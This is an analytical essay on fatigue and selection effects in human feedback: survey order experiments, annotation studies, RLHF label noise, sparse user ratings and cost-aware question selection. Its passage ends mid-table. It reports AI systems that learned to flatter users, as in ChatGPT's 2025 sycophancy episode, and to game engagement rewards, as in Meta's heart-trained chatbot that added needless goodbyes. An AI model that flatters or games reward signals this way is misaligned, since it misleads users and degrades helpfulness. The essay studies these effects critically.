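An ordinary survey can't show what fatigue does to answers, because its late questions differ from its early ones. Researchers often leave sensitive questions until the end so that people have time to get used to the interviewer. If many people then refuse to answer, they may be tired, or the question may be too personal.

To test whether a question's position affects the answers, researchers can ask everyone the same questions but decide at random who gets which ones early. The groups should then be alike on average, so if they answer the same question differently, its position is the likely reason. Researchers can detect this without knowing the true answers. If both groups bought about the same amount, but the group asked later reports fewer purchases, at least one group's answers are wrong.

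This design comes much closer to isolating fatigue than comparing different questions does, but a question's position can affect answers in other ways too. Earlier questions can change how people understand later ones, and in a face-to-face interview the interviewer also gets tired.

### Experiments with long surveys

*Exhaustive or Exhausting?* (Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2022) randomised question order in interviews with about 5,600 people in rural Liberia and Malawi. The interviews took around two and a half hours. The researchers split the middle part into three modules of a little over 20 minutes each and gave each person one of the six possible orders. Questions about household assets, for example, came an average of 77 minutes into the interview in one version and 106 in another.

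The researchers estimate that an extra hour makes people 10–64% more likely to skip a question. A skip here means that the person did not report something, such as a loan or a food they had bought, without visibly refusing to answer. The table shows the topics behind that range. For open questions, people said how many items there were, and for list questions, the interviewer offered a fixed set, such as about 35 foods.

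| Topic | Type of question | Average reported | Fall per extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers given to other people | Open | 0.33 transfers | 64% |
| Village savings groups | Open | 0.21 groups | 28% |
| Transfers received | Open | 0.28 transfers | 27% |
| Purchases on credit | Open | 0.37 purchases | 26% |
| Shocks to the household | List | 13% of items | 19% |
| Non-durable goods | List | 25% of items | 15% |
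| Food | List | 20% of items | 12% |
| Livestock | List | 7% of items | 10% |

The 64% fall comes from a single topic, and the falls for the other three open questions were 26–28%. Six more topics, including loans and durable goods, showed no clear fall, so the range covers only the topics where the researchers detected an effect. Lists may help tired people remember, but the researchers did not assign question types at random, so the topics themselves may explain the difference.

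Reported food spending fell by 25% per extra hour, about twice the fall in the number of foods, so people may have given lower amounts for the foods they did mention. These hourly figures are extrapolations, since changing the order moved a topic by at most about half an hour. The random part began more than an hour into the interview, so we can't tell from the experiment how quickly fatigue sets in.

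A shorter survey experiment in Ghana shows how follow-up questions might add to the problem. Ambler, Herskowitz and Maredia (2020), in *Are We Done Yet?*, used a survey of 1,106 farming households in which one person described the work of everyone aged 14 or over. Each job mentioned led to questions about the type of work, hours and earnings. The researchers randomised the order of the other members. Moving someone one position later reduced the number of activities reported for them by 2.2%. That effect is small for one position, but a typical household had six eligible members, and the section took only about 18 minutes.

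The researchers estimate that fatigue left just under 8% of work activities unreported. The loss was about 10% for women and 5% for men, and 10–12% for people aged 14 to 24, compared with 2% for those aged 35 to 59. Respondents may have considered some people's work less important and so less worth the extra questions. Surveys usually ask about household members in the order they were first listed, which puts young people later and makes the loss worse. A researcher using such a survey could easily conclude that young people work less than they do.

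### Tired or avoiding questions?

People may have reported less because they were too tired to remember, or because they had learned that answering "no" ends the interview sooner. Jeong and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with 780 participants whom they also phoned every two months. After many rounds of calls, the researchers randomised the order of some sections. By then people should have known which answers led to more questions and could have avoided them anywhere in the call, so avoidance alone should not have made a section's position matter. Position still affected how much people reported, which points towards mental tiredness.

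However, people in the main survey also under-reported things that are hard to forget, such as livestock, and that looks more like avoidance. The researchers consider the question open. I would give the phone test little weight, since someone might know the shortcut all along and use it only once they are tired.

Jeong and colleagues cite experiments with mixed results on fatigue. In a phone survey in Ethiopia, asking about food 15 minutes later in the interview reduced the variety of foods people reported by 8–17%. But when Laajaj and Macours randomised the order of skills questions in an experiment with Kenyan farmers, they found no effect.

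### Evidence from annotation

Eckman and colleagues argue that these findings should interest AI developers because labelling looks much like answering a web survey. An annotator reads a prompt and some options, then picks one. Unlike survey respondents, annotators mostly judge things outside themselves, see many similar items, and can often continue until they choose to stop. But both tasks need accurate answers from a suitable range of people, and few AI researchers have training in how to collect them.

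Changing the layout of a labelling task can change the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) tested this by having people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language under five conditions. Eckman and colleagues report that annotators flagged more tweets when the two questions appeared on separate screens than when all the options were on one screen. Models trained on the separate-screen labels also performed better. We would expect this if people satisfice, because a single screen lets them settle on the first option that seems adequate. The result isn't evidence of fatigue, though, since each annotator labelled at most 50 tweets.

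In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Beck and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to flag tweets that appeared later. Fatigue may explain this, but a very hateful tweet can also make the next few seem mild, and people may change their standards as they gain experience. The experiment could not separate these causes.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, studied three students who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language. The students' agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement. The average run of identical labels lengthened from 1.4–1.5 during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The trend was clear for two of the three students.

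The researchers describe the longer runs as a sign of "autopilot", but run length also depends on the mix of tweets. About 15% of the tweets in the finished dataset are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. Correct labels for that mix, in random order, would form runs averaging about 1.6. If there were no positive tweets and the rest were evenly split, the average would rise to 2. Even a modest change in the mix could therefore explain part of the increase.

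The students also did not disagree more on tweets they had labelled quickly. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but they sped up most before agreement dropped. The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the students labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 65 when their labels were more than a day apart. In later batches they spread their work over more days, as tests and the end of the semester approached.

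Busy students may well have been tired. They may also have forgotten how they labeled similar tweets the week before. They could not see each other's labels, but three people who reach the same tweet within a minute may be sitting in the same room. Since every batch contained different tweets, the study can't isolate the effect of fatigue. Repeating some tweets from the first batch in the last would have been a better test.

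### Human labels and labels from a formula

An experiment closer to RLHF gives even weaker evidence. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated figure to stand, walk and run. In one condition, people chose the better example from each pair of movements. In the other, a formula's scores determined the choice. Feedback was collected in ten rounds, and 50 people judged each pair.

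Human and synthetic labels worked about equally well until the last round, after which the figures trained on human labels fell behind. On a scale where 1 equals the result of training directly on the formula, they averaged 0.61 for standing, compared with 0.96 for the figures trained on synthetic labels. The gaps were smaller for walking (0.80 and 0.91) and running (0.53 and 0.60).

The details don't support the idea that this happened because annotators were tired by round ten. The 2,033 participants made an average of 138 judgements each and could stop whenever they liked without penalty, so the last round was not the end of one long session. Agreement between them also rose over the rounds, from about 0.1 to 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect, whereas we would expect tired people to agree less.

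The researchers think the comparisons became harder as both movements came to resemble the target. Rising agreement doesn't fit that explanation very well either. People may also have judged good standing differently from how the formula scored it. The formula supplied the synthetic labels and graded the final performance, which gave those labels an advantage.

I found only one paper that gives an hourly rate of decline in the quality of preference labels. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality fell by 0.03 to 0.08 an hour, depending on the labelling method. The study had five annotators per method, which is too few to support a general estimate.

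### Workers whose accuracy held up

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016). The researchers expected crowd workers to get worse over time. They examined about nine million image annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, collected over three to nine months, and focused on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, which takes roughly five to seven hours.

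Accuracy hardly changed between the beginning and end of a worker's time on a task. It fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images and from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers about them, and rose from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other people's questions and answers. Workers also became about 25% faster at checking, so speed alone is a poor sign of carelessness.

The researchers then tested whether workers were doing the minimum needed to get paid. They randomly assigned 1,134 people to a version of the task that required either 96% or 70% accuracy on test questions. Accuracy was about 94% in both groups, so the lenient rule did not make workers careless. Workers who fell short of the strict rule tended to leave. Of the 267 people who could see both the strict threshold and their score, 200 stopped after falling below it.

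These results can be consistent with the survey experiments for several reasons. First, crowd workers could stop. A worker on Mechanical Turk can close the page and come back tomorrow, which is harder for someone in the third hour of a face-to-face interview. One crowd worker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) would keep going on other tasks but had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes when labelling hate speech.

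Hata and colleagues also measured change over each worker's whole time on the task, which often spanned weeks. If workers got worse every evening and recovered overnight, the long-term trend could still be flat. Their results are therefore better evidence against a permanent decline than against fatigue within a session.

Their measure of accuracy would also miss some satisficing, because a description counted as correct if most of the workers who checked it considered it true, and a vague description can be true of many images. The researchers found that wording became slightly more repetitive. About 7% of the workers describing images, and 2% of those writing questions, resorted to generic sentences that fitted almost any picture.

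Finally, the incentives differed. In Ghana, each "yes" led to several more questions for the respondent. Either answer in the checking task took one click, so answering falsely saved no effort.

When annotators compare two chatbot answers, choosing either one usually takes one click, so they have no reason for motivated misreporting (giving a false answer to avoid extra work). But they can still save a lot of effort by not reading the answers properly. A checker can recognise a false description of an image but may be unable to recognise a careless preference.

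### How tired labels affect a reward model

The damage depends on what annotators do when they stop paying attention. Suppose 65% of attentive annotators prefer A, a short and accurate answer, to B, a long and padded one, and 30% of the labels come from annotators too tired to read either answer. The table applies the Bradley–Terry formula to two things the tired annotators might do instead.

| What the tired annotators do | Labels that favour A | Lead of A in the reward model |
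|---|---|---|
| Nobody is tired | 65% | 0.62 |
| Choose at random | 60.5% | 0.43 |
| Choose the longer answer | 45.5% | −0.18 |

Random choices shrink A's lead, but with enough data the reward model still ranks the right answer first. The margin over 50% has fallen from 15 points to 10.5, so the developer needs roughly twice as many labels to be equally confident about which answer people prefer.

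In this example, the reward model wrongly learns to prefer B, the longer answer, once about 23% of labels come from tired annotators who choose by length. Collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. A system trained with this reward model learns to pad its answers.

Although the percentages are invented, the errors they illustrate are real. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a preference for longer answers and changes in annotators' labels over time among the common problems with preference data, but it treats them as separate problems. The idea that tired annotators prefer long answers more than rested ones do is still a guess. They might just as easily pick the short answer to avoid reading the long one.

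Task design can determine which kind of error a habit produces. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand answer adds random noise if the software places the two answers at random, but favours the newer model if that model's answer always appears on the left.

The order of questions matters for a similar reason. Eckman and colleagues recommend showing items to annotators in random order, so that no single order affects everyone in the same way. This conflicts with methods that let an algorithm choose the next item to label. If the algorithm leaves a certain kind of question until late in the session, annotators will answer those questions when they are most tired.

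### Rested people without a preference

Removing fatigue would not make every label meaningful. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators sometimes have no real opinion on what they are judging. Political scientists found in the 1960s that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same policy question months apart. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot, and a different wording or order might have produced a different one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF comparisons have a clearly better answer, and worry more about value-laden judgements, such as whether something is harmful.

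One paper recommends checking whether people give consistent answers to equivalent questions. In its analysis of existing datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority view of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases and moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. The paper concludes that inconsistent answers lean in particular directions and don't simply cancel out. That may be right, but removing annotators also removes their real opinions, so part of the shift could come from losing people who see harm differently.

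The test used by Ghafouri and colleagues could help to measure fatigue, though they did not study it. A developer could repeat some comparisons early in a shift and others late. The early inconsistency would show how much people's answers vary when they are fresh, and any increase later in the shift would be a better estimate of what fatigue adds.

### A proposed audit of raters' state

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, extend the concern from tiredness to stress and distress. They use "rater state" to mean a person's emotions, attention and self-control while they are annotating. In their model, the chance that a label favours A is an average over the states in which people work:

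P(label favours A) = average over states s of P(a person in state s prefers A)

If fatigue and annoyance shift annotators' judgements independently around a stable preference, the effect is much like random noise, and collecting more labels reduces it. But if annotators do a large share of the work in a state that shifts their judgements the same way, the average stays biased however many labels the developer collects. This can happen even if annotators don't influence each other. Checks for disagreement may miss the bias, because people under the same strain may agree with one another.

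Mathematically, such a bias could survive training, but nobody has yet shown that it exists in RLHF data. The paper offers a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no measured effect. It acknowledges that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who screen harmful content, and much less from people who rank chatbot answers. Another worker, interviewed about hate-speech labelling, said their decision could depend on their mood that day, which suggests that a rater's state may matter, although this is one person's account of a different task.

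Part of the proposed audit would check publicly available models for an unusually intense style of emotional validation. I doubt that finding this style could establish its cause. A model could also learn it from rested annotators who like warm answers, or from users who reward agreement, as OpenAI believes happened with ChatGPT in 2025. Examining the labels directly would be more convincing, but would require records of how long annotators had worked, what they had already seen and when they had taken breaks. Preference datasets often include timestamps but rarely include these other details.

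## Feedback from users of AI products

People who use AI products rate very few of the answers they get, with published rates ranging from about one to about six in every 1,000. A click takes only a second or two, so effort alone probably doesn't explain the low rates. Rated answers also differ from unrated ones, and a model trained on the ratings can learn those differences.

### How products ask

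The least intrusive request is the pair of thumbs buttons under each answer, which many people may not notice. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on an entire ChatGPT conversation once a user rates an answer in it, even if that user has opted out of training. Users may not expect this, and those who opted out for privacy have a good reason not to rate answers.

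Side-by-side comparisons are harder to ignore, and some users of OpenAI's forum dislike the ones in ChatGPT. One, in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, objects to doing unpaid testing and deletes the chat whenever a comparison appears. Another, in *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, wants to help but finds the two columns too cramped to read. Both ask for an opt-out. A third, in *Stupid Feature*, complains about having to choose between two wrong answers or two identical ones.

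Annoyed people are more likely to post, so we can't use these complaints to estimate how common the annoyance is. But the third complaint identifies a real loss of information. When a user chooses between two bad answers, a reward model can't learn from that choice that both are bad, as it could if the user gave each a thumbs-down.

Some products also use pop-up surveys. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes asks users how the session is going. Anthropic's *Data usage* says the survey is on by default, but users can dismiss it, turn it off or change the probability that it appears. The documentation doesn't give the default probability or the share of people who answer. Anthropic's *Changelog* says company administrators can also set the probability for their staff.

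After the rating, a second question may ask for permission to upload the session transcript, and users can tell the tool never to ask that again. Anthropic says it cannot use any of these responses to train its models. The survey therefore adds no training data, but it may make users less patient with other requests.

### How often users give ratings

The most detailed figures come from Google. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a chat assistant in the software that Google's developers use to write code. Its sample was 372 people, chosen at random from those who had made more than 10 requests in nine weeks. They sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations and rated the assistant's replies about 200 times. That is 0.6% of messages, or roughly one rating for every two people.

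The ratings were spread over about 120 conversations, or 2% of the total. A company could report either percentage for the same 200 clicks, so readers need to know what a published rate measures. The study also excluded roughly half of the assistant's users, those who used it least, because the researchers based the 10-request cutoff on the median. These lighter users may have rated answers more or less often than the users in the study.

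Meta reports an even lower rate for hearts, which users of its Meta AI chatbot can add to a message by pressing and holding on it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. A heart is a judgement that the user gives deliberately, although the paper calls it implicit feedback.

People criticise answers in words more often than they click on ratings. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites WildFeedback, a dataset drawn from 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations. Users gave feedback in their own messages in 38,992 of those conversations, and much of it was as brief as "wrong".

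| Product | Feedback counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google's coding chat | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% of messages, 2% of conversations |
| Meta AI | Heart reactions | 0.1% of the chatbot's messages |
| ChatGPT, in WildFeedback | Comments typed in the chat | Just under 4% of conversations |

These rates measure how often people use an optional button, so they differ from survey response rates, which count answers to direct requests. Interrupting users to ask for a comparison would probably get more answers per request, but none of these sources gives a rate for that. With 99.4% of replies unrated, the nonresponse bias formula implies that an average rating is off by almost the whole difference between rated and unrated replies.

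### Looking for reactions in what users type

Nam and colleagues suggest looking for reactions in messages that people have already written. If a developer replies "this doesn't work", there is no need to ask for a rating. The researchers had a language model label each follow-up message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. The model often mistook pasted error messages for anger, so when it labelled a message negative, the researchers separated out the developer's own words and had the model label those again.

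This method could assess about 83% of messages, since the first message in a conversation has no answer to react to. About 7% of all messages were negative, 1% positive and 75% neutral. The method therefore found a reaction in about 8% of messages, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating.

The labels were reasonably accurate. Two of the researchers labelled 50 messages from each category by hand, and the automatic label matched theirs in 75% of cases overall, with 85% for negative messages, 75% for neutral ones and 69% for positive ones. If a quarter of the messages labelled neutral really expressed approval or frustration, the method missed feedback in about 19% of all messages, which is far more than it found. The labels tended to agree with thumbs ratings, but only 32 messages had both a rating and a non-neutral label.

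Written reactions also have a selection problem. Negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. This doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant usually failed, because developers can close the chat once their problem is solved but have to write back if their code still doesn't run. The method also had to exclude the third of conversations that contained only one message, some of which may have ended because the first answer was right.

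Nam and colleagues sensibly present the labels mainly as a way to find conversations worth examining, including examples for training. Someone still has to check whether the assistant was wrong or the developer misunderstood a correct answer.

### Why users stay silent

Nam and colleagues attribute the low rating rate to people's reluctance to interrupt their work, but they didn't test this explanation. Sharma and colleagues asked people directly, in half-hour interviews with 11 experienced chatbot users and 5 inexperienced ones. The researchers use "feedback" to mean any correction or criticism that a person types during a conversation. Most of this feedback only affects the next answer, and it becomes training data only if the developer later collects it.

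When an answer was bad, people usually did whatever took the least effort. They repeated the request, started a new chat, tried another company's chatbot or finished the task themselves. One would give up on feedback if the chatbot got basic things wrong more than twice. The researchers describe four barriers, each of which involves both the chatbot and the user:

- **Common ground.** The chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user abandons the conversation instead of explaining the goal again.
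- **Verifiability.** The chatbot invents facts or sources. Checking them takes time, so users skip it, and they can't give useful feedback on errors they haven't noticed.
- **Communication.** The user can tell that something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the chatbot rarely asks a question that would help.
- **Informativeness.** The chatbot does too little or changes things nobody asked it to change, and the user replies with something like "try again", which doesn't explain the problem.

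The researchers coded the interviews using the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims for cooperative conversation. This made them likely to find about four barriers, so the exact number shouldn't be given much weight.

Several of the inexperienced users gave no feedback because they hadn't known they could, and one said ChatGPT had never asked for it. Annoyance can't explain their silence, and an extra request might well produce more feedback from them, but it would produce less from someone who already deletes chats to avoid comparisons. A low rating rate alone doesn't show whether users are annoyed or unaware that they can give feedback.

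Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface meant to lower the barriers to giving feedback. Users could highlight and comment on part of an answer, undo a step, compare versions side by side, or open a panel in which the model generated questions to clarify a vague complaint. Twenty volunteers did one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ChatGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each.

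| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback messages that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% | Yes |
| Feedback messages that said what to change | 66% | 91% | Yes |
| Feedback messages that were clearly worded | 78% | 85% | No |
| Characters per feedback message | 242 | 585 | Yes |
| Self-rated productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.63 | 3.65 | No |

The new interface made feedback more specific, but the increase in length is harder to interpret. FeedbackGPT automatically added the highlighted text and the comment to the user's message. If the researchers counted the highlighted text, some of the extra characters came from the chatbot's own answer. The paper also claims that users gave feedback more often, but it reports only the length of the messages, not how many there were.

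Better feedback also took more work. Nine of the 20 participants felt that they still bore the burden of giving the right feedback, and some described a higher mental load. They had volunteered for an hour-long study, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether ordinary users would bother to open a comment panel. The interface seems more likely to improve feedback from people who already want to give it than to persuade others to do so.

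### When people choose to teach a system

Users who willingly give feedback can still lose interest. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes Cobot, a software character in the text-based online community LambdaMOO that acted on its own in the chat room and learned from rewards and punishments that people typed. Over five months, 254 users gave 3,171 of them, or about 12 each. Feedback became rarer over time, probably in part because the novelty wore off. But users who are satisfied with a system's behaviour also have less reason to correct it, so a decline in feedback doesn't necessarily mean that they are bored.

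Another experiment suggests that people teach for longer when they can see how the learner is doing. It used TAMER, a method in which a person watches a program act and signals approval or disapproval. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013), 51 people trained a program to play Tetris. Some saw a display of the program's uncertainty and others saw a display of its performance. People who saw either display trained for longer and gave more feedback than those who saw neither.

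However, only the performance display led to better play by the program. The researchers suggest that people concentrate on improving whatever number they can see, so those shown the uncertainty may have tried to reduce it instead of improving the program's play. A chatbot company might get more ratings if it told users what their ratings had changed, though it would have to choose carefully what to show. Users would also be harder to convince, because one thumbs-up has no visible effect on a model with millions of users.

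### What hearts and thumbs reward

Meta's experiment gives the clearest evidence of what can happen when a company trains on its users' occasional reactions. Han and colleagues chose to train on hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or so later. People whose share of messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. People who already liked the product may have both given more hearts and returned more often, so this doesn't show that the answers made them return.

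Users mostly gave hearts in situations such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often at the end of a conversation. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a message would receive a heart. They counted every message without one as a negative example, so a correct answer about tax law that nobody reacted to was labeled the same as a bad answer. Because hearts were very rare, they raised the share of examples with hearts to 10% in training.

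They then trained three versions of a chatbot using this reward model and rewards for helpfulness and safety. The versions differed only in the weight given to this reward model. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
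| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million messages to roughly 1,280. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart in the training data, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye to users who weren't leaving. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

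According to the paper's introduction, training on hearts maintained helpfulness and safety, but both scores fell in the paper's results. The helpfulness scores came from a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' choices, so users' and annotators' judgements conflicted once the weight on hearts was high enough. The annotators weren't necessarily right about everything, but users are unlikely to have wanted more unnecessary goodbyes.

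The random assignment and the single difference between versions make this strong evidence about hearts. OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025 is better known, but it can't isolate the effect of thumbs ratings because the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory could also make sycophancy worse in some cases.

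OpenAI didn't report testing the same update without thumbs ratings. It said the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it didn't announce that it would stop using them.

It isn't clear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings was. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum copy of the company's first explanation, describes them as part of how it teaches its models. OpenAI's longer account calls them an additional reward signal in the GPT-4o update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first time the company had used them as an extra reward. He considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

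The account also does not establish whether selection caused the problem. People who click thumbs-up may like agreement more than other users do. Or most users may enjoy an agreeable answer at the time and regret it later, so that ratings from everyone would still have rewarded flattery. More representative feedback would help in the first case but not the second.

OpenAI couldn't easily tell these apart with its checks before launch. The company tried the update on a small number of users and looked at thumbs ratings, choices in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. The results were good, so it launched the model even though the behaviour felt slightly off to some expert testers. Because thumbs ratings were used both in training the model and in deciding to launch it, any bias in them could go unnoticed.

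OpenAI's planned remedies include an optional early testing phase for people who want to give direct feedback. These people should find requests less annoying, but they will also be more self-selected than ordinary users.

### Estimating which users paid attention

Users chosen at random to compare two responses may still answer carelessly, since they can click either one to dismiss the question. Companies often catch careless annotators by giving them questions with known answers or repeating a question, but they can't easily do this when users write their own prompts.

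*Users as Annotators* instead estimates attention from each user's record of choices between a stronger model, A, and a weaker one, B. Its central assumption is:

P(the user picks A) = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

Here p is the probability that a fully attentive person prefers A's answer, and η (eta) is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If p is 74%, a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 picks A about 55% of the time, and a random clicker picks it 50% of the time.

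The company can't observe attentiveness, so an algorithm estimates it in repeated steps:

1. Start with a guess about how attentiveness varies across all users.
2. For each user, calculate how likely each level of attentiveness is, given that user's choices and the current guess.
3. Revise the guess to fit these results, and repeat until it stops changing.

The company then trains only on answers from users who were probably attentive. It has to know something about p beforehand, because a user's choices depend on both their attentiveness and the gap between the models. A user who picks A 60% of the time could be fully attentive with p at 60%, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 with p at 100%. The paper suggests having experts judge a few dozen pairs to estimate p.

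The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users, each with 50 comparisons. Another reward model supplied the attentive choices, and the rest were random. The researchers kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. For one mix of users, the table shows how often the trained model beat the original as models A and B get closer in quality.

| Attentive preference for A | All users' answers | Filtered by the method | Filtered by true attentiveness |
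|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped when one model was clearly better and made no difference when the two were equally good, as the formula predicts. But the simulated users followed the formula exactly, so the test shows that the algorithm works if people behave as the researchers assume. Real users may skim a long answer and read a short one carefully, but in the researchers' model of user behavior, each person's level of attention is constant.

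The method could also make the selection problem worse. The paper's main version assumes that attentive users all have the same average probability of preferring A. Someone who reads carefully and often prefers the weaker model's plainer style would look careless, and the filter would remove their feedback. It would keep feedback from someone who always picks the longer answer without reading it if the stronger model usually wrote more. The paper suggests grouping similar users to allow for these differences, but this needs enough data on each group.

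Getting enough data on each user may be an even bigger obstacle. If p is 74%, an attentive user would pick A about 37 times in 50 comparisons and a random clicker about 25 times, so the two are fairly easy to tell apart. With five comparisons, a random clicker would still pick A at least four times in 19% of cases, and an attentive user in only 61%. At the rate Google's developers clicked thumbs, the average person would need about 16 years to give 50 ratings. Interrupting people with comparisons would collect answers faster, but it would mean more of the requests that some users already delete their chats to avoid.

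## Choosing questions by information gained minus cost

A company that gets only a few answers from each user needs to choose its questions well. Active learning, a branch of machine learning, lets an algorithm choose which example a person should label next. It usually aims to learn as much as possible from each label, regardless of the burden on the person. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that also considers this burden. It estimates how much it would learn from each possible question, subtracts a cost for bothering the person, and stops when no question is worth its cost.

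### From answers to beliefs

They developed the method for robots. Suppose a household robot has to learn how one person wants it to fetch plates. The designer describes each possible movement by a few features, such as its speed and its distance from obstacles, and the robot scores a movement by a weighted sum:

score = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

The weights differ between people, so the robot starts with a range of possible weights and a probability for each. It shows the person two movements and asks which they prefer. The method assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, under which they make mistakes most often when the two movements' scores are close.

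After each answer, the robot updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new probability of some weights ∝ old probability × probability of the answer given those weights

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the simplest case there are two hypotheses, that the person prefers speed or prefers caution. Suppose these are equally likely at first, and people pick the movement that matches their preference 90% of the time. If the person picks the fast movement, the probability that they prefer speed rises from 50% to 90%.

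### Information gain and easy questions

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. H is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a toss with a 90% chance of heads has 0.469 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits.

The expected information gain of a question is the average reduction in the entropy of the robot's beliefs about the weights. It can also be written as a difference between two uncertainties about the answer:

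expected information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer given the weights)

The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, which would remain even with perfect knowledge of their preferences. For the question about speed and caution, the system assigns each answer equal probability, so the first term is 1 bit. The person answers against their own taste 10% of the time, so the second is 0.469 bits. The difference is 0.531 bits.

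The table compares this question with three others. The last column gives the score from volume removal, an older method.

| Question | System's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical movements | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two nearly identical movements, 52% reliable | 1 bit | 0.999 bits | 0.001 bits | 0.50 |
| A fast and a cautious movement, 90% reliable | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.50 |
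| A safe movement and a crash, with 90% of everyone picking the safe one | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits | 0 | 0.18 |

A question scores well if the system can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently, so the designer doesn't have to add a separate preference for easy questions.

"Easy" here refers only to making the decision, though. A choice between two 400-word answers is easy in this sense if one is plainly better, even if reading them takes minutes. The formula covers only the difficulty of deciding, so the separate cost has to cover the rest of the burden, including reading time.

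### Why volume removal can choose identical options

Volume removal treats the system's beliefs as a volume of possible weights. Each answer shrinks every hypothesis according to how poorly it predicted that answer, and the method picks the question expected to remove the most volume before rescaling. The expected amount removed is:

volume removed = 1 − sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers

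These are the probabilities the system assigns to the answers, so the score doesn't account for the person's uncertainty. With two options, the score is highest when the system assigns both answers equal probability. Two identical movements meet this condition, but either answer halves the weight of every hypothesis, and rescaling then returns the system's beliefs to what they were.

Near-identical options have the same problem. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the one a person prefers. To cut this range in half, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which hardly anyone could tell apart. According to the paper, volume removal had worked in practice because computers usually failed to find the highest-scoring question and ended up with a more informative one.

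Adding an "About Equal" button also prevents identical options from getting the highest score. In the version that Bıyık and colleagues simulated, a person shown two equally good options would press it about 46% of the time. ChatGPT users who complain about having to choose between two identical answers are asking for something similar.

### When to stop asking

With the cost included, the system looks for the question Q that maximises:

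net value = expected information gain of Q − c(Q)

Bıyık and colleagues suggest the annoyance cost, c(Q), could reflect how long a question takes, how hard it is to interpret, or how many similar questions the person has already seen. Under their stopping theorem, the system should stop asking questions if and only if the best available question has a negative net value.

Suppose the system can keep asking about speed and caution with new pairs of movements, at a cost of 0.2 bits each.

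| Answers so far | Probability of the leading hypothesis | Gain from the next question | Net value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.531 bits | +0.331 | Ask |
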